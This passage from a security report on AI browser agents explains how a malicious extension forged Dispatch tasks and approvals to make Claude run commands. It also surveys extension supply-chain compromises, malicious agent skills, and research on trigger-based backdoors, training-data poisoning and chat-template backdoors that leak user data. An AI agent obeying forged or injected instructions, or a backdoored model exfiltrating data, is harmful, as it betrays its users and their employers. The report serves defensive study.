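Calculator is a harmless program that researchers often use to prove they can run code. An attacker's package could have opened something else, such as a program that copies the user's files. Forever Security did not demonstrate any theft, and it reports no real attacks.

As in the first version of ClaudeBleed, the approvals failed because the attacker could reach the channel meant for the user's answers. According to Anthropic's Dispatch documentation, Claude forwards permission requests to the user and treats them as denied after ten minutes without an answer. This time limit protects users who are away from their devices, but it does not stop a script that answers within a second. If Anthropic had accepted approvals only on the phone or in the desktop application,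 a script on claude.ai could not have approved the requests.

Another layer of protection failed to contain the command. According to Anthropic's release notes, Cowork ran in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, when it was introduced in January 2026, but Calculator apparently opened on the real computer. Dispatch gives programming tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the installation may never have gone through the virtual machine.

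Weizman calls the result a sandbox escape, although the extension itself stayed inside the browser's sandbox and, as Weizman acknowledges, within its browser permissions. The extension gave instructions to a confused deputy that was already outside the sandbox. Fixing every bug in the sandbox would therefore not stop this attack.

### From a home computer to a work computer

Dispatch carries instructions between devices, so the browser and Claude Desktop can be on different computers. Weizman describes how an attacker could use this to get into a company.

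Suppose an employee's home browser has a malicious extension. The employee uses the same personal Claude account at home and on their work laptop, where they have turned on Dispatch. The extension sends a task through claude.ai, and Claude Desktop carries it out on the laptop. The employer may have blocked every unapproved extension on the laptop, but it doesn't control the home browser. A programmer's laptop may hold the company's source code and cloud credentials.

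Forever Security has not shown the attack reaching a second computer. The Hacker News reports that the researchers tested it with the browser and Claude Desktop on one computer. The attack could plausibly reach another device because Dispatch is designed to send tasks between devices. A test would still be useful, since a second computer might involve a check or restriction that was absent from the first test.

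The researchers told The Hacker News that they had seen personal Claude accounts at their customers' offices with cross-device Dispatch turned on. They did not say how many, and their company, Forever Security, has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells security for such computers.

A company may also have trouble controlling Dispatch through its own Claude subscription. Anthropic offers Dispatch on some Pro, Max and Ultra plans, which individuals buy, but not on Team or Enterprise plans. The company's Claude administrators presumably can't change settings on an employee's personal account, so the company would have to control the application on the employee's laptop.

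### Has Anthropic retired Dispatch?

Anthropic has closed Dispatch to new users but doesn't seem to have retired it. Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report as valid on 19 May and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found internally. The researchers say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it planned to retire Dispatch and was aiming for the end of that month.

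The flaw was still exploitable when Weizman published the attack on 4 November. Two days later, The Hacker News found that the Dispatch help page, updated late the previous week, did not mention a retirement. The page says existing users "can keep using it for now".

Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November don't announce a retirement either, and its undated documentation describes Dispatch as a working feature. These pages are imperfect evidence. For example, the help page says Dispatch works on Linux, but the documentation lists only macOS and Windows, so at least one of them is probably out of date.

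Anthropic could also have blocked access from claude.ai on its own servers without retiring Dispatch or updating the desktop application, but there is no public statement that it did. SecurityLab found no CVE, severity score or fixed version for ThisBash. People who still use Dispatch have no good way to tell whether they are exposed, so it is safest to assume that they are.

Anthropic's advice doesn't help them much. The help page tells users to make sure they know how to disconnect or revoke access quickly, but as The Hacker News notes, it doesn't explain how. Its safety warning covers mistakes, phishing links and malicious content that Claude might encounter, and doesn't mention browser extensions.

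### Remote Control and Cowork

Weizman claims that Cowork sessions and Claude Code Remote Control both allow the same attack. Forever Security has not published a test of either feature. Anthropic has not publicly responded to the claim, but its documentation helps show how plausible it is.

Remote Control lets people use claude.ai or the mobile app to continue a Claude Code session running on their own computer. According to Anthropic's *Remote Control*, the session keeps its access to the computer's files and MCP servers. Access from the website, which was apparently an oversight in Dispatch, is an advertised feature of Remote Control, so an extension that controls claude.ai may well be able to type into an open session.

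An attacker could use Remote Control only if the user had already started a session or set it to connect automatically. The user must also confirm once that they want to enable it. The attack would then depend on how the session handles approvals, which could differ from how Dispatch handles them.

Anthropic also offers a check called Trusted Devices, which is off by default. When it is on, users must enrol each browser, phone or desktop application they want to use for Remote Control, and must have signed in within the past 18 hours. They can renew an older sign-in with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey. Anthropic introduced the check for companies on 25 June, six weeks after Forever Security's report, but its release notes don't connect the two.

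Trusted Devices partly addresses Weizman's objection that being signed in to a website does not prove that the user authorised a command. It would stop an extension in an employee's unenrolled home browser. But it checks the device and the time of the last sign-in and does not establish who wrote a particular instruction, so an extension in an enrolled browser could probably act during the same 18 hours as the user.

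A similar attack may work on Cowork, but this is less certain. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork*, people can start a session on claude.ai, and the session can reach local files, the browser and the computer while the desktop application is open. A forged task could presumably use the same access. But Cowork now runs its sessions on Anthropic's servers, so a package that Claude installs during a task might run there instead of on the user's computer. An attacker could still have Claude send out local files, though this is less than ThisBash achieved.

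Cowork matters more than Dispatch in the long run. In September, Anthropic began making Cowork's abilities available in every conversation, starting with Pro and Max plans. New users already can't get Dispatch, so retiring it would affect only existing users, while the number of people who can reach their computer from claude.ai keeps growing. The Trusted Devices check also covers Cowork's access to the computer, but again only for people who turn it on.

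### Which attack is more realistic?

The table compares the two demonstrations with the more serious versions that the researchers described but did not carry out.

| Attack | Starting access | What the user must do | Final power | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, with an impersonated extension | An extension loaded from the disk | Turn on developer mode and load the extension | Run any command on the computer | Demonstrated by SquareX |
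| Comet, through a flaw in Perplexity's site | A script on a trusted page | Probably just visit a malicious page | Run any command on the computer | Not demonstrated |
| ThisBash on one computer | An extension that can run scripts on claude.ai | Install the extension, turn on Dispatch and leave Claude Desktop open | Run commands that Claude accepts | Demonstrated by Forever Security |
| ThisBash on two computers | The same extension on a different computer | Also use the same Claude account on both computers | Run commands that Claude accepts on the second computer | Not demonstrated |

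ThisBash started from a more realistic position than SquareX's attack. Many people install extensions that can change the websites they visit, but few turn on developer mode and load an extension from a folder. The ThisBash victim also didn't have to do anything once the attack began. But ThisBash affected only people who had turned on Dispatch, while SquareX says its attack worked on every Comet installation for macOS and Windows.

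The attacks also differed in whether they needed a language model to cooperate. In SquareX's account, the script's command went through the Agentic extension to the computer without needing a model's agreement. In ThisBash, the attacker had to persuade Claude, which hesitated. A more cautious model might have refused, at least when the package was unfamiliar. But programmers often install unfamiliar packages, so an agent that always refused to do so would be of little use.

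According to The Hacker News, an attacker could also use a legitimate extension in ThisBash if it had a security flaw or had received a compromised update.

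## How a trusted extension becomes malicious

An extension can take over an agent only if it is running in the victim's browser. Persuading people to install an unknown extension is slow, so many attackers look for one that already has users. They trick its developer into granting access, steal the key used to publish new versions, or buy the extension. In other cases, the developer makes the extension malicious after years of keeping it harmless. Some attackers publish a new extension under the name of a product people trust.

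### How an update reaches the browser

Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically by default. This is normally good for security, because users get fixes without having to do anything. A malicious update travels the same way:

1. Someone with publishing access uploads a new version of the extension to the store.
2. The store reviews the new version, approves it and releases it.
3. Browsers check for new versions every few hours while they are running, and download the one they find.
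4. Each browser compares the new version's permissions with the access the user has already granted. If the new version needs more, the browser disables the extension until the user agrees.
5. If it doesn't need more, the new code replaces the old code without a message and takes over its permissions and stored data.

A translation tool that can read and change every website could start copying passwords in its next version without a warning. An attacker therefore gains most from an extension that had broad access from the start.

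Once the malicious version is installed, the attacker may not need the store again. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) explains that Manifest V3, Google's current extension format, forbids extensions from running code downloaded from a server, so that reviewers can see all the code in the package. But an extension can still download settings, such as a list of websites to watch, and some attackers have found ways to run downloaded code anyway.

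### Tricking a developer: Cyberhaven

Cyberhaven sells software, including a Chrome extension, that stops employees from leaking company data. On 24 December 2024, a Cyberhaven employee received a phishing email aimed at extension developers. The attacker had sent it to the extension's published support address.

According to Cyberhaven's own analysis (2024), the link led to a genuine Google page that asked whether an application called "Privacy Policy Extension" could have access to the employee's account, and the employee agreed. The attacker never learned the password. The account had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, but Google did not ask for a second factor. These protections mainly guard the sign-in, and the employee had granted access through Google's normal procedure for connecting other companies' applications.

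The attacker then copied the real extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result, which passed the Chrome Web Store's review. *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024), by the company's chief executive, reports that the malicious code was active from 01:32 UTC on 25 December until 02:50 the next day, and affected only browsers that updated in that period. Cyberhaven's security team noticed at 23:54 on 25 December and removed the malicious version within an hour.

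The code looked for people signed in to Facebook and took their access tokens, cookies and advertising account details. It also watched for certain QR codes on Facebook, apparently to help the attacker get past further security checks. Ting wrote that the attacker was also after logins to AI platforms, but the technical analysis found no targets other than Facebook. It did find a request to ChatGPT's website containing the prompt "check", but the malicious code did nothing with the answer.

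Cyberhaven was one of many victims. SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) gave the first estimate of the number of users. By 2 January, the UAE Cyber Security Council had reported at least 36 compromised extensions with about 2.6 million users, in a notice published by Abu Dhabi's financial centre, ADGM (2025). Both user counts include everyone who had the extensions. Fewer people received the malicious versions, and fewer still were signed in to Facebook.

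### Stealing a publishing key: Trust Wallet

A company can let its software upload new versions of an extension to the store with a secret key, so that no one has to sign in. Anyone who steals the key can publish new versions too. This happened to Trust Wallet, whose extension stores the secrets that control people's cryptocurrency.

In November 2025, an attack called Sha1-Hulud spread malicious code through npm packages used by many companies. It exposed Trust Wallet developers' secrets, and the company believes these gave the attacker the source code for its browser extension and its Chrome Web Store key. The attacker added a backdoor to the source code and submitted it as version 2.68. The store released it automatically on 24 December, after it passed Google's review. Trust Wallet's own release process includes a manual review, but the key let the attacker skip it.

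The malicious version sent wallet data to a server whose address imitated Trust Wallet's. The thefts became public the next day, when independent investigators noticed them. Other researchers flooded the attacker's server with traffic to slow it down, and Trust Wallet re-released its last clean version with a higher version number, 2.69, so that browsers would install it as an update.

Trust Wallet counted 2,520 emptied wallets and losses of about $8.5 million. Users were at risk if they opened version 2.68 and logged in before 11:00 UTC on 26 December. The company promised to repay victims and received more than 5,000 claims, about twice the number of affected wallets, so it had to work out which were false.

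#### Compromised libraries

Sha1-Hulud reached Trust Wallet through software libraries, which the attacker used to steal a key. A compromised library could also end up inside an extension itself. Developers bundle other people's code into their extensions, so a malicious library would ship with the next version and have all of the extension's permissions. The developer would publish that version as usual, perhaps without knowing about the malicious code.

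Some libraries collect users' data by design. Koi Security cites earlier research by John Tuckner of Secure Annex, which found that the data broker BiScience gives extension developers a library for collecting and selling their users' browsing data. Developers choose to include it, so this is not a supply-chain compromise in the usual sense, but the effect on users is similar because code from a company they have never heard of runs inside an extension they installed for another purpose.

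### Buying an extension: QuickLens

Buying an extension is often legal and easy. Make Tech Easier reports that sellers advertise extensions on auction websites, and that the new owner keeps the permissions users gave the previous owner. Users receive no notice, although the developer's details in the store change.

QuickLens, an extension with about 7,000 users, let people search with Google Lens, Google's image search tool. Its developer offered it for sale on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it, according to The Hacker News (2026). The owner named in the store changed on 1 February 2026, and the malicious update followed on 17 February.

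The update kept the search tool working, so users had little reason to suspect anything. It also removed security headers from every website's responses and contacted a server every five minutes for new code, which then ran on each page the user opened. Tuckner found that this code never appeared in the extension's files, so someone who inspected them would have seen only a harmless-looking function for adding images to a page. SC Media reports that the attackers tried to steal cryptocurrency and that the store has removed QuickLens.

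The new version requested additional permissions, including declarativeNetRequestWithHostAccess and webRequest, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*. Users may not have seen a warning, because these permissions only let an extension modify or watch traffic on sites it can already access. Without alerting its users, an extension can therefore gain the kind of control over network traffic that BragJack used.

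The same developer had created ShotBird, a screenshot tool with about 800 users, which also turned malicious after a change of owner. ShotBird could not start a program itself, so it displayed a fake Chrome update on the pages people visited to persuade them to do it. According to monxresearch-sec's report, the attacker's server controlled whether victims got a file to download or a command to copy. On Windows, victims who followed the instructions installed a program that could steal the passwords saved in their browser.

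Larger purchases have followed. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) describes a campaign that Socket, a software security company, calls Superior. According to CyberInsider, the attackers built 14 of the extensions themselves and acquired five from legitimate developers. One of the five, a tool for copying text from websites that block copying, had about 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge when the malicious code arrived. TechSpot's headline, *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users*, implies that all of them had cryptocurrency stolen. The evidence doesn't support that, and many of them presumably owned none.

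### Changing behaviour after years of service

#### ShadyPanda

A patient attacker can run an extension that works normally for years and then make it malicious, instead of buying one that users already trust. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that extensions from a group Koi calls ShadyPanda had worked normally since 2018. In mid-2024, an update added a backdoor to five of them. By then, the five had about 300,000 users, and the store had given one of them, Clean Master, a "Featured" badge.

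The five extensions checked for new code every hour and could run it with full access to the browser, The Hacker News (2025) reports. They recorded every website people visited and sent that history to the attackers. If someone opened the browser's developer tools, the code switched to harmless behaviour, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025).

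Most of the 4.3 million in the headlines comes from another operation. In 2023, the publisher of Clean Master on Edge added five more extensions to Microsoft's store, and these collected data from more than 4 million installations. Only the extensions in the smaller group worked properly for years before turning malicious. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists a later Koi report that attributes 8.8 million infected browsers to the group behind ShadyPanda.

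The wait before an extension becomes malicious can also be shorter. LayerX found a group of TikTok video downloaders with more than 130,000 users, many of which behaved well for their first six to twelve months, according to ThaiCERT's *Fake TikTok Downloader Extensions on Chrome and Edge Spy on Over 130,000* (2026). Some had also earned a "Featured" badge.

#### Urban VPN

Urban VPN Proxy is a less clear-cut case, because its developer is a registered company that partly disclosed what it was doing. The extension offers a free VPN, a service that hides the user's internet address, and had more than 6 million users on Chrome. On 9 July 2025, version 5.5.0 began copying users' conversations with AI chatbots. Koi found the same code in seven other listings by the publisher and put the total at more than 8 million users.

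When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or another targeted chatbot, the extension placed a script in the page. The script intercepted the page's network traffic and extracted every prompt and answer. The extension sent them to Urban VPN's servers whether or not the VPN was connected. Users could stop this only by removing the extension.

The company disclosed in its privacy policy that it collected AI prompts and answers and shared prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". The setup message for new users also mentioned AI chats, but presented the collection as a protective feature. In the store, the developer declared that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. People who had installed the extension before July never saw the setup message, because they received the change as an automatic update.

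The disclosure in Urban VPN's privacy policy is a weak defense when it comes to people who were already using the extension. They had agreed to a VPN and had no reason to read the policy again.

### Copying a known brand: the AITOPIA imitations

AITOPIA makes a legitimate sidebar that lets people talk to several AI models while they browse. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two copycat extensions with added code to steal conversations. One had more than 600,000 users and a "Featured" badge, and the other had more than 300,000.

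The copies worked as chat assistants and asked permission to collect anonymous data. If the user agreed, they recorded complete conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and the address of every open tab, and sent both to the attackers every 30 minutes. The addresses alone could reveal search terms or the names of a company's internal tools. A user who removed one of the extensions saw a page offering the other.

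OX reported both extensions to Google on 29 December 2025. Google replied the next day that it was reviewing the report, and the extensions were still available then. They were no longer in the store when SecurityWeek published *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*.

Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) reports that the smaller extension was removed from the store on 14 January and returned within two weeks. It kept the same ID, so people who had never uninstalled it could receive its new versions. The operator removed the code that stole conversations and published harmless versions for months. On 31 July, a new version added 21 lines that opened an advertising link whenever the extension was updated or removed. The operator apparently hoped to earn a commission each time, and could create more chances by releasing more updates.

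An unwanted tab is only a nuisance, but Netskope, which sells tools for blocking such extensions, reasonably argues that the operator could have delivered anything else in the same way. Google had already removed this extension once for stealing data. It was still in the store on 25 August, with 200,000 users.

Imitations of AI products continue to appear. Tom's Guide's *A fake Perplexity AI Chrome extension was secretly tracking browser searches* describes another from 2026.

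### How common are malicious AI extensions?

Seetharam and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks studied how attackers were using the popularity of AI. They collected 5,551 Chrome extensions released between 1 January and 15 September 2025 that had AI-related words in their names or descriptions.

The team first looked for suspicious signs in each extension's store listing, such as a developer with a bad record, very few users or fake-looking reviews. They then examined the code for attempts to hide its purpose or download more code. They also watched which servers the extensions contacted and whether the extensions changed web pages, redirected traffic or sent out private data. People reviewed the candidates before the team classed any as malicious.

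This produced 154 previously unreported malicious extensions, 2.8% of the sample. The true share could be higher or lower, because the researchers don't report how many malicious extensions their method missed or how many harmless ones it may have wrongly flagged. They added 187 extensions from earlier public reports, for a total of 341.

The study then focuses on 29 extensions that presented themselves as generative-AI tools. According to the abstract, these came from the full set of 341 extensions, but according to a later passage, they came from the 154 that the researchers found themselves. The paper's list has 30 names, 18 from earlier reports and 12 from the team's own work. If the list is right, most of the 154 new discoveries didn't pose as generative-AI tools. One of those offered Pokémon cursors and led users to unwanted software.

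Four of the cases show how the generative-AI group behaved:

- **Perplexity Search** changed the browser's search settings. When someone typed a question, it went to the attacker's server first and then on to the real Perplexity, so the user got a normal answer.
- **DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant** started with two harmless versions. A later version contacted a known malicious server while it continued to answer questions through the real DeepSeek service. The developer had also scrambled the extension's main script of about 8,000 lines again, which made it hard to see what had changed.
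- **Photoroom AI Photo Editor** displayed a false message that the user's version of Chrome did not support the extension, with a button to download another browser. The attacker earned a commission on each installation. At least 68 similar extensions belonged to the same campaign.
- **Supersonic AI** was an email assistant that sent the contents of messages to an outside server. In a test, it sent a LinkedIn verification code as soon as the user opened the email.

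The evidence against Supersonic AI is weaker than the evidence against the other extensions. It sent users' emails to a server whose address matched the product's name, but an honest assistant that writes replies or summaries on a server also has to send emails there. The researchers show that the extension collected sensitive messages and that its reviews might be fake, but not that anyone misused the messages. The extension may be malicious, but flagging every extension that collects emails this way would also catch many ordinary AI tools. This makes AI extensions hard to screen, because the features users install them for often require sending private text to a remote server.

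Supersonic AI had 26 users and the fake DeepSeek assistant had about 350, while the AITOPIA imitations had 900,000. Because a few popular extensions account for most of the exposure, the number of malicious extensions is a poor measure of how many people they harm.

### How long malicious extensions stay available

The known cases suggest that it matters a great deal who published the malicious version.

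| Extension | Who published the malicious version | Malicious from | Outcome | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven | An outsider with phished access | 25 December 2024 | Replaced on 26 December 2024 | About 25 hours |
| Trust Wallet | An outsider with a stolen key | 24 December 2025 | Replaced by 26 December 2025 | About two days |
| AI Sidebar, after its return | Its own developer | 31 July 2026 | Still in the store on 25 August 2026 | At least 25 days |
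| Urban VPN Proxy | Its own developer | 9 July 2025 | Still in the store when Koi published in December 2025 | More than five months |
| ShadyPanda's five extensions | Their own developer | Mid-2024 | Removed by December 2025 | Well over a year |

Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet were victims, so they had every reason to act. They watched for problems and could publish a clean version, which automatic updates then delivered to users. When the developer is the attacker, nobody with publishing access wants to repair the extension, and users have to wait for an outsider to notice. Buying an extension therefore gives an attacker more time than breaking into a developer's account, although the purchase costs money and may leave evidence.

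These are only the discovered cases, so the typical time could be longer. Seetharam and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing that malicious extensions can stay in Chrome's store for long periods and that many extensions contain known vulnerabilities. They also cite a 2025 analysis of more than 300,000 extensions, 51% of which requested more access than the analysts considered safe. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that many extensions also have no active maintainer. An abandoned extension can keep its users and permissions for years, and its developer may welcome an offer to buy it or may not notice if a stranger publishes an update.

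Public exposure doesn't always end a campaign either. *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* found that most of the extensions DomainTools was tracking remained in Google's store after several security companies had written about them. Urban VPN's developer published harmless versions in January 2026, and three of its extensions returned to the store after being removed. Their return may be justified if the new versions are harmless, but the AI Sidebar had also returned in harmless form before its operator added the advertising link.

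Removing an extension from the store stops new installations, but existing copies can stay in people's browsers. Koi researcher Tuval Admoni warned that ShadyPanda's backdoor remained on infected browsers after the stores removed the extensions.

A store may also remove an extension because of what it could do. In 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, a tool for web developers with about 900,000 users on Chrome and 700,000 on Edge, after researchers found that it could harvest data, according to TechRadar. This finding is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the extension took data from its roughly 1.6 million users.

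### How many agents could one bad update reach?

An attacker who wants to hijack agents needs victims who have both the malicious extension and a vulnerable agent. A rough estimate takes three numbers:

exposed users = users of the extension × share who receive the update × share of those who also run a vulnerable agent

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose an ordinary shopping extension has 300,000 users and 80% of them receive a malicious update before anyone stops it. If 0.5% of those people run an agent that the extension can take over, the result is:

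300,000 × 0.80 × 0.005 = 1,200 exposed users

The update reaches 240,000 people, but only about one in 200 of them has an agent worth attacking. That share is a guess, but it has some basis. Claude in Chrome had 12 million users in July 2026, well below 1% of Chrome's users.

The share of users who run a vulnerable agent can be much larger for a different extension. Someone who installs a tool for saving Claude prompts is far more likely to use Claude in Chrome than someone who installs a shopping tool. If 10% of the 240,000 run a vulnerable agent, the number of exposed users rises to 24,000. An estimate based on the average for all Chrome users would be least accurate for AI sidebars and prompt managers, which are also the extensions most likely to have access to an agent's trusted page.

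The share of users who receive the malicious update depends mostly on how long it stays available. If the developer notices within a day, as Cyberhaven did, many browsers will not have updated yet. After several months, nearly everyone who still uses the extension will have the malicious version.

The share of people with a vulnerable agent changes as vendors fix their products. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists five affected products, but people who have updated Chrome and Edge no longer count as exposed to those flaws. The extension also needs permission to change the agent's trusted page. The calculation counts the people an attacker could try to reach, and some attempts may fail because the agent refuses or asks for approval.

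### Has a real attack used someone's agent?

As of December 2026, no public report describes a malicious extension that commanded a victim's AI browser agent in a real attack. The extensions in the known incidents stole cookies, conversations, browsing histories and cryptocurrency, or made money from advertising. They did this with their own code and the permissions they already had.

Two extensions resembled an agent takeover, but neither needed to take over an agent made by somebody else. According to The Hacker News, Unit 42 found that "Chrome MCP Server - AI Browser Control" posed as a tool for automating the browser with AI but gave an attacker remote control. The attacker used people's interest in agents to get the extension installed. DomainTools found that an extension for saving Gemini chats as PDF files had full access to Chrome's debugging tools, which let an extension operate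 web pages.

Attackers have had the opportunity, however. Urban VPN's script ran inside the pages of Claude, Gemini and Perplexity and could intercept their network traffic. Researchers later sent commands to agents from much the same position. The company used the script to read conversations, but a later update could have made it write messages in them. ShadyPanda's operators could likewise have sent new code to their 300,000 users within an hour.

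The hypothetical calculation suggests why the attackers might not have targeted agents. An attacker whose update reaches 240,000 browsers can try to steal cookies from all of them, but might find an agent in only 1,200. Cookie theft is also well understood and does not depend on a language model following injected instructions. Agents could become a more attractive target as more people use them, or for an attacker who wants something from one particular company.

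Attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. Researchers often find malicious extensions because the extensions send data to a suspicious server. An extension that controlled an agent could instead have it email the data from the victim's own account, and the agent's history would show what looked like the user's request. The extension would still have to contain or download the code that wrote the request, so an investigator who examined it closely could find the attack.

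Attackers already put malicious instructions in add-ons for other AI agents. Liu and colleagues studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to coding agents such as Claude Code. They gathered 98,380 skills from two public collections, ran the suspicious ones in isolated test environments and confirmed 157 as malicious. Some stole passwords and keys with ordinary code. Others contained hidden or misleading instructions meant to make the agent act against its user. One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills.

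A skill is easier to abuse than a browser agent because the agent is supposed to follow the skill's instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to break into a channel meant for the user. The study shows that people publish such attacks, but it doesn't show how many users the attacks have harmed. The collections removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

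## Compromised models and services behind the agent

Unlike an attacker with a malicious extension, an attacker who controls the language model, or the connection to it, does not need a separate way to get commands to the agent. The agent already queries the model for its next action and carries out the reply.

If a user asks the agent to email them a summary of an article, a hostile model could add an action the task doesn't need, such as opening a web address that contains the user's latest emails. The extra action arrives from the usual server in the usual format. The attack doesn't require hidden instructions in a web page or a message forged by an extension. Checking where the prompt came from, as Lee and colleagues recommend, doesn't help, because the user did write it.

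The user might refuse the extra action if the agent asks for approval. But the model often writes the explanation for an action, so a hostile model can make the action sound reasonable.

### Who supplies an agent

Several companies and individuals can influence what an agent does, and some agents depend on all of them.

| Supplier | What it provides | What an attacker there could do |
|---|---|---|
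| Model developer | The weights, which are the numbers that determine a model's behaviour | Train the model to misbehave in certain situations |
| Distributor of downloadable models | A copy of the model, often converted to another format | Offer an altered copy |
| Model host | The servers that run the model | Swap the model or change its replies |
| API intermediary | One connection to many companies' models | Read and change requests and replies |
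| Agent's vendor | The trusted page | Send commands to users' agents |
| Tool provider | Data and functions, often connected through MCP | Return false data or hidden instructions |
| Skill author | Instructions and code for particular tasks | Include harmful instructions or code |

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds collections of ready-made prompts and the software packages developers use to build agents. If developers copy a prompt with hidden instructions from one of these collections, every agent they build with it will receive those instructions.

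With Claude in Chrome, Anthropic fills most of these roles, and users can't use another company's model. Other products give users more choice. Seven of the nine products that Lee and colleagues studied store an API key, which people typically need to use their own account with a model provider. Browser Use, an open-source framework for web agents, also works with models that people download and run themselves.

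This freedom is common among AI agents. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a service that connects to many models. Of the 25 applications where the option was relevant, 23 let users supply their own credentials or a different server address. People use this option to save money or get around regional restrictions, but it also lets them choose a supplier that nobody has checked.

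### A model that misbehaves on a trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. The attack on a web agent goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker gets examples into the training data in which the trigger appears together with a harmful action.
2. A developer trains the model on these examples and many ordinary ones.
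3. The developer tests the model, which performs well because the tests don't contain the trigger.
4. The agent later reads a page that contains the trigger, and the model returns the harmful action.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) defines two measures. The attack success rate is how often the agent takes the harmful action when the input contains the trigger, and the false triggering rate is how often it does so when the trigger is absent. An attacker wants a high attack success rate, and a false triggering rate close to zero so that nobody notices the backdoor by accident.

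#### Backdoors in web agents

The most detailed tests on web agents come from Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*. They trained small open models on about 45,000 examples, each pairing a web page with the agent's next action. To make a poisoned example, they copied an ordinary one, added text that the agent could read but a person could not see, and replaced the correct action with a call that sent the user's goal to an outside server.

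An agent trained on data with 454 poisoned examples, 1% of the total, leaked the goal in 99.1% of test tasks that contained the trigger. The attack needed at least 225 poisoned examples to have any effect. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who measured only task performance would not have noticed the poisoning.

An attacker may not need access to the training data. Developers often collect training examples by recording a strong agent as it explores websites. Boisvert and colleagues put malicious instructions on some of those websites, and the strong agent sometimes obeyed them. The researchers then trained a smaller agent on recordings that included these mistakes. With 2.3% of its training data poisoned, the smaller agent leaked information in about 92% of tasks where it saw the same instructions, up from 41% before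 the training.

When the researchers trained a poisoned model on thousands of clean web examples, the backdoor remained and the attack still succeeded every time. This test was harsher than most developers would face, because a quarter of the starting model's training data had been poisoned.

Reinforcement learning did not help either. In τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the researchers rewarded a poisoned agent for each task it completed. Its task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate stayed above 99%. An agent that leaked a customer's details still earned the full reward if it then solved the customer's problem.

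These results are good evidence that someone can put a backdoor in a web agent, but weaker evidence about the agents most people use. The models used for the web tasks had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the one trained on the poisoned websites completed only 16% of its ordinary tasks. The agents also had a ready-made function for sending data to an outside server. Without one, an attacker could make the agent open a web address containing the stolen text, as BrowserOS did in Lee and colleagues' demonstration.

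The choice of harmful action also affects how noticeable the attack is. In another version, the backdoor made the agent visit the attacker's website. That worked 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, so a user would probably notice. A leak is easier to hide because the agent can resume its task afterwards.

An earlier experiment, BadAgent, tested more visible actions. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), triggers in a web page made BadAgent's models click a malicious element or buy a product the attacker chose. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time, but half of the training data in the main experiments was poisoned.

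#### How many poisoned documents does a large model need?

An outsider can't easily add examples to the data a company uses to train its agent. It is much easier to publish documents on the web, where developers collect most of the text for a model's initial training, or pretraining. The usual objection is that a few bad documents would have little effect among billions of good ones.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this objection in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more training text, as developers normally do. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

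For every size of model, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The number of documents needed stayed about the same across model sizes, whereas an attacker who had to poison a fixed percentage of the data would need more documents for each new generation of models.

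The number of documents here (250) is close to the number of examples in the web-agent study (225) only by coincidence. The documents were part of pretraining, while the examples were recorded agent actions used in later training, where they made up about 0.5% of the data. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than recognising a situation and sending private data to a particular server.

Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened as the model continued training on clean text. So it is unclear whether someone could gain control of a commercial browser agent by publishing a few hundred web pages.

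### An altered copy of an honest model

An attacker can also tamper with other parts of a model file without changing the weights. Many people run open models in GGUF, a format that stores a compressed model in a single file. Model developers often don't publish GGUF versions, so users download copies that volunteers have converted. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026.

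Each file contains a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation in the format the model expects. It runs every time someone uses the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can create a backdoor by adding fewer than ten lines to this program, without any training. The researchers work for Fujitsu and Pillar Security, which sells AI security products.

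They demonstrated the attack on Browser Use with a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family:

1. The researchers altered the template in a copy of the model and ran Browser Use with that copy.
2. They asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop and gave it a name, an address and card details.
3. When the checkout form appeared, the template recognised the labels for the card number and security code, and added a hidden instruction to the model's input.
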